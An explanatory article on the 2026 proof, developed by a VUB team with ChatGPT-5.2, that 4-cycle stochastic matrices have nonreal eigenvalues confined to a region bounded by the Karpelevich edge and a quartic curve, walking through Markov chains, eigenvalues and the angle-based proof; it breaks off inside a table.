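# The ChatGPT-5.2 proof of the Ran–Teng conjecture at Vrije Universiteit Brussel

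## The 2026 proof and the matrix theory behind it

On 21 February 2026, five researchers at the Data Analytics Lab of Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) reported a proof of a conjecture in matrix theory. Brecht Verbeken, Brando Vagenende, Marie-Anne Guerry, Andres Algaba and Vincent Ginis had developed it in conversation with ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking), which was then available to anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription. The mathematicians André Ran and Zhixuan Teng had proposed the conjecture in 2024. It gives an exact boundary for the nonreal eigenvalues of a certain family of 4×4 matrices. (A matrix is a table of numbers, and its eigenvalues describe the effect of applying it repeatedly.) Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues (2026) described the process and published the chats and drafts in *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs* (the February paper). Vagenende, Verbeken and colleagues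 (2026) presented the finished theorem on 7 May in *On the Spectral Region of 4-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (the May paper).

### The team and the model

The problem was in the team's own field. In *Eigenvalue regions and realising monotone stochastic matrices*, Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry (2025) had worked on the same kind of question for a different family of matrices. According to VUB's announcement, *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, Verbeken was a postdoctoral researcher, and Ginis and Algaba were professors. Ginis also had a post at Harvard.

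ChatGPT is the chat service of the company OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 was the family of language models that OpenAI put behind it on 11 December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) listed three variants: Instant for everyday questions, Thinking for deeper work such as going through mathematics step by step, and Pro for hard questions worth a longer wait. Thinking is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it generates a stretch of intermediate text, often a long one, in which it can try out steps and drop them again. The Brussels team used the "thinking extended" setting, which gives that stage more room. (Their first experiments, which they did not save, ran on its predecessor, GPT-5.1.)

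In OpenAI's own tests, which used a programming tool and the maximum reasoning effort, the model solved 40.3% of the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, and 14.6% of the hardest tier. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026 and moved existing threads to GPT-5.5, according to the release notes reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026).

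### A chain of four rooms

A Markov chain is a process that moves randomly among a fixed set of states, where the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. For example, a visitor could move through four rooms arranged in a ring by tossing a coin every minute, staying put on heads and walking to the next room on tails. In the table below, each row represents the visitor's current room, and each column represents the room a minute later.

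| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Room 1** | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| **Room 2** | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **Room 3** | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Room 4** | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

No entry is negative, and each row sums to 1 because the visitor has to end up somewhere. Mathematicians call a square table with these two properties a row-stochastic matrix. Every such matrix gives the step probabilities of some Markov chain.

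If each room holds a number, v₁ to v₄, a visitor now in room 1 will find ½v₁ + ½v₂ on average a minute from now. The matrix A turns the list v into the list Av, which gives this average for each starting room. For some lists other than all zeros, though not most, Av is v multiplied by a single number λ. Then λ is an eigenvalue of A and v is an eigenvector. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) is always an eigenvector, with λ = 1, because an average of ones is one.

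Some of these lists contain complex numbers. One example is (1, i, −1, −i), where i is the square root of −1. From room 1 the average is ½ + ½i. From room 2 it is −½ + ½i, which is ½ + ½i times i, and the same pattern holds for rooms 3 and 4. So ½ + ½i is an eigenvalue, and it is nonreal, meaning it has the form a + bi with b not zero. The May paper gives the general version of this example, in which the visitor moves on with probability x and the four eigenvalues are 1, 1 − x + ix, 1 − x − ix and 1 − 2x.

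After n minutes, a nonreal eigenvalue λ has multiplied its part of the process by λⁿ. A complex number a + bi can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (a, b). Its length, √(a² + b²), is the modulus, and its angle from the positive real axis is the argument. Multiplying complex numbers multiplies their lengths and adds their angles, so the modulus of λ sets the decay per step and the argument sets the turn. The eigenvalue ½ + ½i has modulus 0.707 and argument 45°, which gives a damped oscillation that shrinks by 29% and turns by an eighth of a circle every minute. After eight minutes it has gone round once and is a sixteenth of its original size. The nonreal eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, whose imaginary parts cancel in the actual probabilities.

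If the visitor starts in room 1, the chance of finding the visitor there after n minutes is ¼ + ½ · (0.707)ⁿ · cos(45° · n), for n of 1 or more. For the first eight minutes this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.281 and 0.281. In the long run the visitor spends a quarter of the time in each room, so the probability settles at 0.25, but first it drops to half that value, climbs back past it, and goes through a few ever smaller swings. A positive real eigenvalue below 1 can only produce plain decay, and a negative one produces a term that changes sign at every step. Any other rhythm requires a nonreal eigenvalue.

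Limits on where the eigenvalues can lie therefore limit how a random process can oscillate, which is one reason people outside pure mathematics care about them. Physicists study continuous-time chains in much the same way. According to *Thermodynamic Geometric Constraint on the Spectrum of Markov Rate Matrices* (2025), Ohga and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues of these chains lie in a wedge of the complex plane whose width depends on the strongest thermodynamic force around a cycle.

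### Kolmogorov's question

A biased coin would give the ring of rooms different eigenvalues. The spectral region of a family of matrices is the set of all points in the complex plane that are eigenvalues of at least one matrix in the family. Because the region records eigenvalues one at a time, it doesn't show which four numbers can occur together as eigenvalues of the same 4×4 matrix.

For row-stochastic matrices, the eigenvalue region lies within the disc of radius 1 around the origin. *Eigenvalues of Doubly-Stochastic Matrices* (Mashreghi, 2017) gives a short proof. Suppose v is an eigenvector with Av = λv, and let vᵢ be an entry of v with the largest modulus. Since row i of A is nonnegative and sums to 1, λvᵢ is a weighted average of the entries of v. Its modulus is therefore at most |vᵢ|, so |λ| is at most 1.

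A two-state chain that stays in its first state with probability p and in its second with probability q has eigenvalues 1 and p + q − 1, so the spectral region for two states is the real segment from −1 to 1. Verbeken and Ginis (2026) recorded in *A proof of the Karpelevič theorem via invariant polygons* that the region for three states is a triangle with corners at 1 and at −½ ± 0.866i (the nonreal cube roots of 1), plus the real segment from −½ to −1.

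Andrei Kolmogorov asked in 1938 what the region is for matrices of every size. Many authors, including Johnson and Paparella in *A matricial view of the Karpelevič Theorem* (2016), give the year as 1937. Munger, Nickerson and Paparella suggested in *Demystifying the Karpelevič theorem* (2023) that this error came from a misattribution by Gantmacher in 1959. Romanovsky had already found in 1936 that the region for n×n matrices touches the unit circle exactly at the roots of unity of order up to n, which are the numbers that give 1 when raised to some power from 1 to n.

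Dmitriev and Dynkin (1946), in *On characteristic roots of stochastic matrices*, solved the problem for matrices of sizes two to five and partly for larger ones, using the angles of complex numbers. Their work relies on the fact that a nonreal λ is an eigenvalue of some n×n row-stochastic matrix exactly when multiplication by λ maps some polygon with at most n corners into itself. If λ is an eigenvalue, the entries of its eigenvector are points in the complex plane. Each row of the matrix makes λ times one of these points a weighted average of all of them, so the result lies within the polygon they span. Conversely, if multiplication by λ maps a polygon into itself, each moved corner is a weighted average of the original corners, and these weights form the rows of a suitable matrix.

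In the four-room chain, the polygon is the square with corners 1, i, −1 and −i. Multiplying by ½ + ½i rotates the square by 45° and shrinks it so that its corners lie on the midpoints of the original sides. Multiplying by a number with the same angle but a slightly larger absolute value would put the corners outside the original square, and no other polygon with four or fewer corners allows a larger absolute value at that angle.

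Fridrikh Karpelevich completed the answer in 1951, for every n. The boundary of the region consists of arcs that join neighbouring roots of unity on the circle, and the points of each arc satisfy a polynomial equation. Hisashi Ito put these equations into a much handier form in 1997. Let an arc run between the points at p/q and r/s of a full turn, as fractions in lowest terms with q smaller than s, and let m be n/q rounded down. Then the points t of the arc satisfy

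tˢ(t^q − β)ᵐ = αᵐt^(qm),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and β = 1 − α. For n = 4 the region is the Karpelevich region K4, and its upper half has three arcs (the lower half is the mirror image):

| Arc of K4 | Equation |
|---|---|
| from 1 to i | (t − β)⁴ = α⁴ |
| from i to −½ + 0.866i | t⁴ − βt − α = 0 |
| from −½ + 0.866i to −1 | (t² − β)² = α²t |

The arc from 1 to i is a straight segment, t = 1 − α + αi, on which the real and imaginary parts add to 1. The fair-coin eigenvalue ½ + ½i is its midpoint. K4 also contains every point on the line segment between the origin and any boundary point.

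The general question had an answer by 1951, but people found it hard to use. Munger and colleagues called Karpelevich's statement "long and complicated" and his methods "at best, nebulous". Ito had shown only that his own version was equivalent to Karpelevich's, so it still depended on the original proof. Johnson and Paparella supplied the explicit matrix for each arc that had been missing for general n, with a single adjustable parameter that moves its eigenvalue along the whole arc. Kirkland, Laffey and Šmigoc then worked out the boundary point at any given angle in *The Karpelevič Region Revisited* (2020). Munger and colleagues set out what a direct proof of Ito's version would have to establish, and proved some of it.

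### Why zeros reopen the question

Karpelevich's theorem covers all row-stochastic matrices of a given size together. In applications, the matrices often have an extra constraint, commonly that certain entries must be zero, which forbids the corresponding steps. For instance, the visitor in the ring of rooms can never go directly from room 1 to room 3.

Forbidding steps removes matrices from the family, so the spectral region stays within K4 but may shrink. The theorem does not determine how much of K4 remains, because the removed matrices may include all those that had a given point as an eigenvalue. For example, the corner −½ + 0.866i is an eigenvalue of a chain that cycles through rooms 1, 2 and 3 and never leaves room 4 if it starts there. That chain needs a door from room 3 to room 1, which the ring does not have. Whether some permitted chain also has this eigenvalue is a separate problem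 for each pattern of zeros.

Researchers have had mixed success with other kinds of extra rule. Kirkland found the eigenvalue region for stochastic Leslie matrices, which are used to model populations with age classes, in every size. For monotone matrices, in which a higher present state makes a higher next state likelier, the region is known only up to size three. Doubly stochastic matrices, whose rows and columns all sum to 1, have been the hardest case. Perfect and Mirsky conjectured in 1965 that their region for size n is the union of the regular polygons with up to n corners inscribed in the unit circle with one corner at 1. Bouthat (2026) reports in *New Results on the Doubly Stochastic Inverse Eigenvalue Problem* that the conjecture is true up to size four and false at size five, with no known results for larger sizes.

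The failure at size five illustrates the difference between a conjecture and a theorem. Mathematicians have reason to believe a conjecture, typically because it holds in every case they have tried, but it becomes a theorem only when someone proves it. For a spectral region, trying cases means computing the eigenvalues of many matrices and checking whether any fall outside the proposed boundary. Mashreghi and Rivard refuted the Perfect–Mirsky conjecture in 2007 with a family of matrices that depends on one parameter t between 0 and 1. Eigenvalues fall outside the boundary only when t is between about 0.471 and 0.549, and even then not by much, so a numerical search could easily have missed them.

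Numerical evidence supported Ran and Teng's conjecture. They had worked out the regions for 3×3 matrices with prescribed zeros. For 4×4 matrices, they studied chains in which each state either stays put or moves to the next one in a fixed circle, and the probability of staying can differ from state to state.

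## What Ran and Teng conjectured

The conjecture comes from Ran and Teng's 2024 paper *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in dimension three*, published in the *Electronic Journal of Linear Algebra*. The paper builds on a much-studied problem, which is to determine which lists of numbers can be the complete set of eigenvalues of a matrix without negative entries. Mathematicians have solved it for matrices up to size four, but it remains open from size five on, according to a Washington State University dissertation, *The Nonnegative Inverse Eigenvalue Problem* (2026). Ran, who researches linear algebra, operator theory and control theory at VU Amsterdam, and Teng added the condition that certain entries have to be zero. Their paper analyzes the 3×3 case in full but has only some remarks and two conjectures about 4×4 matrices. The conjecture about states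 in a ring is Conjecture 20.

The 3×3 results already covered a ring of three rooms. In the upper half-plane, the nonreal eigenvalues fill the region between a line segment and a circular arc. Both start at the corner −½ + 0.866i. The segment runs to 1, and the arc runs to 0 along the circle of radius 1 around −1. For all 3×3 row-stochastic matrices, the region is a triangle, and the ban on walking backwards removes the part between its left side and the arc. The region for four rooms is similar, but its curve is harder to describe and much harder to justify.

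### The matrices and the polynomial

A 4-cycle matrix has four free numbers, the holding probabilities α₁ to α₄. Each is the visitor's chance of staying another minute in the corresponding room.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Room 1** | α₁ | 1 − α₁ | 0 | 0 |
| **Room 2** | 0 | α₂ | 1 − α₂ | 0 |
| **Room 3** | 0 | 0 | α₃ | 1 − α₃ |
| **Room 4** | 1 − α₄ | 0 | 0 | α₄ |

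The conjecture tests an eigenvalue a + bi with the polynomial

G(a, b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b².

As Verbeken and colleagues restate it, Conjecture 20 is that if a matrix of this form is irreducible and all four holding probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, then every nonreal eigenvalue a + bi lies in the Karpelevich region K4 and satisfies a > 0 and G(a, b) > 0. Irreducible means that the chain can get from any state to any other, which is always true here.

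Where a is positive, lying in K4 means that a plus the absolute value of b is at most 1. The conjectured region therefore has two edges in the upper half-plane. The right edge is K4's straight edge from 1 to i, which Karpelevich's theorem had already settled, and the left edge is the curve G(a, b) = 0 from i to 0. Only the curve and the condition that a is positive were conjectural.

### Where the curve comes from

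G looks arbitrary, but it comes from a simple kind of chain. Suppose the visitor lingers only in room 1, with holding probability α, and passes through rooms 2, 3 and 4 in exactly one minute each. The matrix then has one self-loop, meaning a single state that can step to itself. For an eigenvector v, the rows of the three rooms without a self-loop give v₃ = λv₂, v₄ = λv₃ and v₁ = λv₄, so v₁ = λ³v₂. The row of room 1 gives (λ − α)v₁ = (1 − α)v₂. Together these equations give λ³(λ − α) = 1 − α, and solving for α gives

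α = (λ⁴ − 1)/(λ³ − 1).

A probability is a real number, so the fraction on the right must be real. For a nonreal λ = a + bi, the fraction is real exactly when G(a, b) = 0.

At α = 0 the visitor just goes round the ring, and the upper nonreal eigenvalue is i. At α = ½ it is about 0.119 + 0.814i. The curve reaches its rightmost point, about 0.167 + 0.553i, at α = 5/6, then bends back towards 0 as α approaches 1.

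Ran and Teng had proved that the one-loop matrices reach this curve, so the true region extends at least that far. They had not proved that nothing lies beyond it. A one-loop matrix uses one of the four available parameters, and an uneven mixture of four holding probabilities might push an eigenvalue slightly further left. According to Verbeken and colleagues, the numerical evidence against this was substantial, but as with the Perfect–Mirsky conjecture, a search could have missed a narrow exception.

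### Which oscillations a ring allows

The condition G > 0 is easier to interpret when the eigenvalue is given by its modulus r and argument θ, the decay and the turn per step. Substituting a = r cos θ and b = r sin θ gives

G = r²(r² + 2r cos θ + 4 cos² θ − 1).

If θ is at most 60°, then 4 cos² θ is at least 1 and the bracket is positive whatever r is. An oscillation with a period of six steps or more can therefore decay arbitrarily fast. Between 60° and 90°, the bracket is positive only if r is greater than −cos θ + √(1 − 3 cos² θ), so there is a limit to how fast oscillations with periods between four and six steps can decay. The limit becomes stricter as the period approaches four steps, where r would have to be 1 and the oscillation would not decay at all.

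There is an intuitive reason to expect this. To get round four rooms in barely more than four minutes, the visitor can hardly ever pause. But random pauses are the only thing that makes the visitor's position uncertain, so a visitor who hardly ever pauses stays predictable for a long time. (This is a heuristic, and it doesn't produce the exact curve.)

A few sample points show how the conditions work together. All have b > 0, so K4 limits a + b where a is positive.

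| Eigenvalue | a + b | G(a, b) | Can a 4-cycle matrix have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.5i | 1 | 1.25 | Yes, on the right boundary |
| 0.5 + 0.6i | 1.1 | 1.37 | No, it is outside K4 |
| 0.2 + 0.6i | 0.8 | 0.08 | Yes, in the interior |
| 0.119 + 0.814i | 0.933 | 0 | Yes, on the left boundary, with one self-loop |
| 0.05 + 0.6i | 0.65 | −0.185 | No, although it is in K4 |
| −0.1 + 0.1i | 0 | 0.016 | No, because a is negative |

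The point 0.2 + 0.6i passes. It is an eigenvalue of a chain that, to three decimal places, keeps the visitor in room 1 with probability 0.774 and in each of the other rooms with probability 0.044. The point 0.05 + 0.6i fails. Here a² = 0.0025 and b² = 0.36, so G = 0.4125² + 0.005 − 0.36, or about −0.185. This eigenvalue has modulus 0.602 and argument 85.2°, so its oscillation loses about 40% of its size per step. At that angle, a ring of four allows only losses between about 7% and 9%, which correspond to moduli between about 0.907 and 0.926.

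Other 4×4 row-stochastic matrices can have the eigenvalue 0.05 + 0.6i. In one example, the visitor stays with probability 0.1375, moves to the next room with probability 0.6875, and goes to each of the two remaining rooms with probability 0.0875. For the list (1, i, −1, −i), the average from room 1 is 0.1375 + 0.6875i − 0.0875 − 0.0875i, which is 0.05 + 0.6i. The other rooms follow the same pattern. This chain occasionally steps backwards or across the ring, which a 4-cycle matrix forbids. So if someone measured this eigenvalue accurately enough in a four-state process, they could rule out a one-way ring without observing a single forbidden step.

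The last row of the table shows why the conjecture needs the separate condition a > 0. The equation G = 0 also has solutions with negative real part, and in that half-plane the polynomial is positive at some points that are not eigenvalues of any 4-cycle matrix.

The zeros remove the left half of K4, except for real eigenvalues. The upper right part of K4 is the triangle with corners 0, 1 and i, and the curve cuts off about 23% of its area.

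### From containment to an exact region

Under Conjecture 20, all the eigenvalues lie in the region, but the conjecture would still be true if parts of the region contained none. The one-loop matrices show that the left boundary is attained, but not whether eigenvalues fill the interior.

The Brussels team aimed for more. They noticed that the right boundary, too, is attained within the family, by the chains whose four holding probabilities are equal. With both edges accounted for, the conjecture looked like most of a complete description, and they wrote that description out as a target theorem before asking ChatGPT for a proof strategy. It says that the nonreal eigenvalues of 4-cycle matrices are exactly the nonreal numbers a + bi with

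a ≥ 0, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a, b) ≥ 0,

and that every one of these points is an eigenvalue of some matrix in the family. This is also the substance of the theorem that Vagenende and colleagues proved in the May paper, which adds that the real eigenvalues fill the interval from −1 to 1.

The exact version is more useful in practice because, with the theorem, a suitable chain is guaranteed to exist for every point that passes the tests. If only containment were known, the tests could rule points out, but a point that passed might still be impossible.

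### Strict and non-strict inequalities

The conjecture has G > 0 where the theorem has G ≥ 0 because the two allow different matrices. In the conjecture, every holding probability is strictly between 0 and 1, so the visitor can always either stay or go. The May paper also allows holding probabilities of 0, which adds the one-loop matrices and, with them, eigenvalues on the left boundary. In the conjecture's narrower family, eigenvalues can come arbitrarily close to that boundary but never reach it.

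G ≥ 0 doesn't by itself imply G > 0. The May paper's proof shows that a point on the left boundary can be an eigenvalue only if at least three of the four holding probabilities are 0. When all four are positive, no nonreal eigenvalue lies on the curve, so the inequality is strict. The condition a > 0 then follows too, because on the imaginary axis G is b⁴ − b², which is negative for b between 0 and 1 and zero at b = 1, so G > 0 rules out all these points.

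The right boundary needs no such change. Matrices with four equal, positive holding probabilities still have eigenvalues exactly on the segment. The narrower family reaches every nonreal point that the wider one does, except those on the left boundary.

If a room's holding probability is 1, nobody can ever leave it. The target theorem in the February paper allowed this, and the May paper does not, but the difference doesn't affect which nonreal eigenvalues are possible. If nobody can leave room 4, for example, every entry below the diagonal of the table is zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. These are the four holding probabilities, which are all real. A later paper on rings of any size, *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), shows that allowing holding probabilities of 1 adds no eigenvalues when the number of states is even, and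 at most the point 0 when it is odd.

### Who had a use for the answer

The question was narrow. It concerned matrices of one size with one pattern of zeros, and it appeared in the remarks of a paper mainly about matrices of a different size. But it belonged to an established line of work. *The NIEP*, a survey of the nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem, covers both Kolmogorov's single-eigenvalue question and versions of the problem that restrict the matrix by a graph. For specialists, the ring of four was a manageable test of how a pattern of zeros affects K4.

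Outside matrix theory, the region is most likely to be useful to people who model a process that passes through stages in a fixed order and then starts again. A stage with holding probability α lasts 1/(1 − α) steps on average, so choosing the four holding probabilities sets the four mean durations. The region shows which combinations of frequency and decay rate such a model can produce across all choices of durations. If an observed oscillation falls outside it, changing the durations will not make the model fit, and the model needs more stages or another kind of step.

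Verbeken and Ginis give the example of a molecule that goes through a cycle of one-way chemical reactions in continuous time. If the reaction rates have an upper limit, a standard conversion turns them into holding probabilities. The same region then shows whether rates below that limit can produce an oscillation with a given frequency and decay.

They also point out a connection with population biology. When its states are renumbered, a one-loop matrix becomes a stochastic Leslie matrix, and nonreal eigenvalues with modulus close to 1 govern the slowly fading waves in a population's age structure. Kirkland had settled the Leslie case, so the points on Ran and Teng's curve were already known. It was still unknown whether they remained the limit when every state could have a loop.

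## How the proof turns eigenvalues into angles

To show that a number λ lies outside the spectral region, the proof must rule out every choice of the four holding probabilities. It does this by replacing each holding probability with an angle. For an eigenvalue above the real axis, the four angles always add up to 360°, and four angles with a fixed sum are much easier to study than a polynomial equation of degree four. Dmitriev and Dynkin used this substitution in 1946 for small matrices without prescribed zeros, and the Brussels team pointed ChatGPT to this method when asking for a proof strategy.

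### From a matrix to one product

A number λ is an eigenvalue of A exactly when the determinant of λI − A is zero. The table λI − A has λ − α₁ to λ − α₄ on the diagonal and −(1 − α₁) to −(1 − α₄) in the places for moving on. The determinant of a 4×4 table is a sum of 24 products, each with a plus or minus sign. Each product uses one entry from each row and each column.

For a 4-cycle matrix, 22 of these products contain a zero, for a reason that Verbeken and Ginis spell out for rings of any size. Row 1 has nonzero entries only in columns 1 and 2. A product that takes column 2 there has used that column up, so it must take column 3 in row 2, column 4 in row 3 and column 1 in row 4. A product that starts on the diagonal has to stay on it, by the same reasoning. The diagonal contributes (λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)(λ − α₃)(λ − α₄). The full cycle contributes the product of the four moving probabilities,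 with a minus sign. The determinant is therefore zero exactly when

(λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)(λ − α₃)(λ − α₄) = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)(1 − α₄).

In the fair-coin ring, every α is ½ and λ = ½ + ½i is an eigenvalue. Each factor on the left is then ½i, and its fourth power is 1/16, which equals the fourth power of ½ on the right. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so rearranging the four holding probabilities among the rooms leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

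The drafts that Verbeken and colleagues published reach the same equation through the eigenvector, which takes a little longer but gives a useful picture. Row 1 of Av = λv reads α₁v₁ + (1 − α₁)v₂ = λv₁, or

v₂ = v₁ · (λ − α₁)/(1 − α₁).

The other rows have the same form, so each room's entry is the previous room's entry times a complex number. Four steps lead back to v₁, so the product of the four multipliers must be 1. This argument divides by the entries of v, so the drafts first show that none of them is zero. A zero in one room would force zeros all the way round the ring, but an eigenvector can't be all zeros. Conversely, if the product is 1, one can set v₁ = 1 and compute v₂, v₃ and v₄ in turn, and the last row will also hold.

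### Four angles

The next step is a change of letters. Let tₖ = 1 − αₖ be the probability of moving on from room k, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, and let z = λ − 1. Then λ − αₖ = z + tₖ, and the equation becomes

(z + t₁)(z + t₂)(z + t₃)(z + t₄) = t₁t₂t₃t₄.

The right side is now visibly a positive real number, while the factors on the left are all nonreal, so their angles must add up to a multiple of 2π.

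Nonreal eigenvalues come in mirror-image pairs, so it is enough to study λ = a + bi with b greater than 0. The number z + tₖ is the arrow from αₖ on the real axis up to λ. Its angle uₖ, measured from the positive real direction, lies between 0° and 180° because the arrow points upwards.

As the holding probability α grows from 0 towards 1, the foot of the arrow moves right while its tip stays at λ, so the arrow's angle grows. At α = 0 the foot is at the origin and the angle is m = Arg λ. As α approaches 1, the angle approaches M = Arg(λ − 1), the direction of λ from the point 1, but never reaches it because every holding probability in a 4-cycle matrix is less than 1. The possible angles therefore form the interval [m, M), and each angle in it belongs to exactly one holding probability.

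School trigonometry recovers that probability from the angle. The arrow rises by b and runs a − α horizontally, and the cotangent of an angle is the horizontal distance divided by the vertical one. This gives

α = a − b cot u,  t = b cot u + 1 − a,  |z + t| = b/sin u.

The cotangent is zero at 90° and negative beyond, so its value always determines the angle. The arctangent needs more care, and the first draft used it incorrectly.

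### What the product says about angles and lengths

Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, so the left side of the equation has the angle u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄. A positive real number has angle 0°, or any number of full turns. The sum must therefore be a multiple of 360°. Four angles between 0° and 180° have a sum between 0° and 720°, both excluded, and the only multiple in that range is 360° itself. In radians, which the formulas use from here on,

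u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ = 2π.

With five rooms the sum could also be 4π, which is one reason why larger rings needed another paper.

The lengths must agree too, so |z + t₁| · |z + t₂| · |z + t₃| · |z + t₄| = t₁t₂t₃t₄. Taking natural logarithms turns these products into sums. Vagenende and colleagues give each angle the value

F(u) = log|z + t| − log t = log(b/sin u) − log(b cot u + 1 − a),

and the condition on the lengths becomes

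F(u₁) + F(u₂) + F(u₃) + F(u₄) = 0.

uₖ is the angle from one room's entry in the eigenvector to the next, and F(uₖ) is the logarithm of the factor by which the entry's size changes. Around the whole ring, the angles add up to one full turn and the changes in size cancel out.

The point 0.2 + 0.6i shows how this works in numbers. For this λ, m is about 71.6° and M about 143.1°, and one chain that has it as an eigenvalue gives these values:

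| | Holding probability | Angle u | Stretch factor | F(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Room 1** | 0.774 | 133.71° | 3.667 | 1.299 |
| **Rooms 2, 3 and 4, each** | 0.044 | 75.43° | 0.648 | −0.433 |
| **Once round the ring** | | 360° (sum) | 1 (product) | 0 (sum) |

In room 1, where the visitor lingers, the eigenvector's entry turns by more than a third of a circle and grows almost fourfold. The other three steps together undo the growth and complete the turn.

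### One sum on one set

The May paper collects all this in two definitions. The feasible set P contains every list of four angles from [m, M) whose sum is 2π. The function Ψ gives each list the total

Ψ(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) = F(u₁) + F(u₂) + F(u₃) + F(u₄).

A nonreal λ above the real axis is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix exactly when P is not empty and Ψ takes the value 0 somewhere on P. An eigenvalue gives a list of angles with Ψ = 0. Conversely, such a list gives holding probabilities α = a − b cot u, each at least 0 and less than 1.

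The advantage is that the values of Ψ fill an interval. Any mixture of two lists in P, such as the list halfway between them, also has angles in [m, M) that sum to 2π. One can therefore move in a straight line between any two lists in P without leaving P, and Ψ changes continuously along the way. If Ψ is negative at one end and positive at the other, it must be 0 somewhere in between. It is therefore enough to know how low and how high Ψ can go, instead of searching through all combinations of four holding probabilities.

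The bottom of that interval gives the right boundary of the spectral region, and the top gives the left boundary. Deriving the left boundary takes more work and also requires Karamata's inequality, a result on convex functions.

### Why the real part is between 0 and 1

One of the theorem's conditions follows before F comes in at all. Four angles with the sum 2π have the average π/2, or 90°. They can't all lie above their average or all below it, so the interval [m, M) has to contain 90°:

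m ≤ π/2 < M.

By the first inequality, the arrow from 0 to λ doesn't lean to the left, so a is at least 0. By the second, the arrow from 1 to λ leans to the left, so a is less than 1. If a is outside this range, P is empty. For example, the point −0.1 + 0.1i has m = 135°, and four angles of at least 135° add up to at least 540°.

Conversely, if 0 ≤ a < 1, then P contains at least the list of four right angles. An arrow at 90° has its foot directly below λ, at a, and this list corresponds to giving every room the holding probability a.

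One of the conjecture's two open parts was to prove that a can't be negative. Once the angles are set up, the proof of this part takes only these few lines.

### Why F is convex

To find the lowest value of Ψ, the proof uses the shape of F. A function is strictly convex if its graph always bends upwards, so that its slope keeps increasing. A positive second derivative guarantees this. Differentiating F once gives

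F′(u) = −cot u + b/(sin² u · (b cot u + 1 − a)).

The third draft carries out the second differentiation line by line. Over a common denominator, all the terms with a cotangent in the numerator cancel, which leaves

F″(u) = ((1 − a)² + b²)/((b cot u + 1 − a)² sin² u).

The numerator is positive because b is not zero, and the denominator is the square of t times the square of sin u, both positive. So F is strictly convex on [m, M). The May paper states this for all angles between 0 and π, which is slightly too broad a range. From M onwards, t is zero or negative and has no real logarithm, so F isn't defined there. This doesn't affect the proof, because every angle in it is below M.

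In their later paper on rings of any size, Verbeken and Ginis put F into a form that makes the calculation almost unnecessary:

F(u) = log(sin M/sin(M − u)).

One way to get this is the law of sines, which says that the sides of a triangle are proportional to the sines of the opposite angles. Take the triangle with corners α, 1 and λ. Its angles are u at α, π − M at 1 and M − u at λ. The side from α to λ has length |z + t| and lies opposite the corner 1. The side from α to 1 has length t and lies opposite λ. Their ratio is therefore sin M/sin(M − u), and F is the logarithm of that ratio. The derivatives are now short:

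F′(u) = cot(M − u),  F″(u) = 1/sin²(M − u).

In this version, F depends on λ only through the angle M. The other angle, m, only sets where the allowed interval begins. As u approaches M, the sine in the denominator approaches 0 and F grows without limit, which matters for the upper end of Ψ.

### Jensen's inequality and the right boundary

Jensen's inequality is the fact that the average of a convex function's values at several points is at least its value at the average of those points. For instance, if a graph bends upwards, the midpoint of the straight line between two points on it lies above the curve.

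For four angles with a fixed sum there is a short proof. Draw the tangent to the graph of F at π/2 and call its slope s. A graph that bends upwards never falls below its tangent, so

F(u) ≥ F(π/2) + s(u − π/2)

for every allowed angle u. Now add up this inequality for u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄. The terms with s add up to s(2π − 4 · π/2), which is 0, and what remains is

Ψ(u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) ≥ 4F(π/2).

At a right angle the sine is 1 and the cotangent is 0, so F(π/2) = log b − log(1 − a). (The arrow then stands upright on the point a. Its length is b, and the distance from its foot to 1 is 1 − a.) The result is the lower bound

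Ψ ≥ 4 log(b/(1 − a)).

If b is greater than 1 − a, the fraction is greater than 1 and its logarithm is positive. Then Ψ is positive on all of P, and λ can't be an eigenvalue. Every eigenvalue above the real axis therefore satisfies a + b ≤ 1, and by reflection every nonreal eigenvalue satisfies

a + |b| ≤ 1.

Karpelevich's theorem already implied this inequality, but the finished proof needs only a tangent line to establish it for 4-cycle matrices. Verbeken and Ginis point out that Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito had similarly combined an eigenvector's turns with Jensen's inequality for continuous-time chains that can also step backwards.

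The bound cannot be improved, because chains with four equal holding probabilities reach it. If every room has the same moving probability t, the product equation is (z + t)⁴ = t⁴. Its nonreal solutions are z = −t ± ti, which give the eigenvalues λ = 1 − t ± ti on the straight edge and its mirror image.

No other 4-cycle matrices have eigenvalues on this edge, except at the point 1. Because F is strictly convex, its graph touches the tangent only at π/2, and Ψ reaches its minimum only when all four angles are equal. On the edge that minimum is 0, so the four angles must be right angles and every room must have the holding probability a. For example, the fair-coin ring is the only 4-cycle chain with the eigenvalue ½ + ½i.

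### A point just outside

The point 0.5 + 0.6i lies slightly beyond the edge, with a + b = 1.1. Its real part is between 0 and 1, so P is not empty. The allowed angles run from about 50.2° to 129.8°. The lower bound is 4 log(0.6/0.5), which is 4 log 1.2, or about 0.73. Some lists from P show how Ψ behaves:

| Angles | Holding probabilities | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 90°, 90°, 90°, 90° | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.73 |
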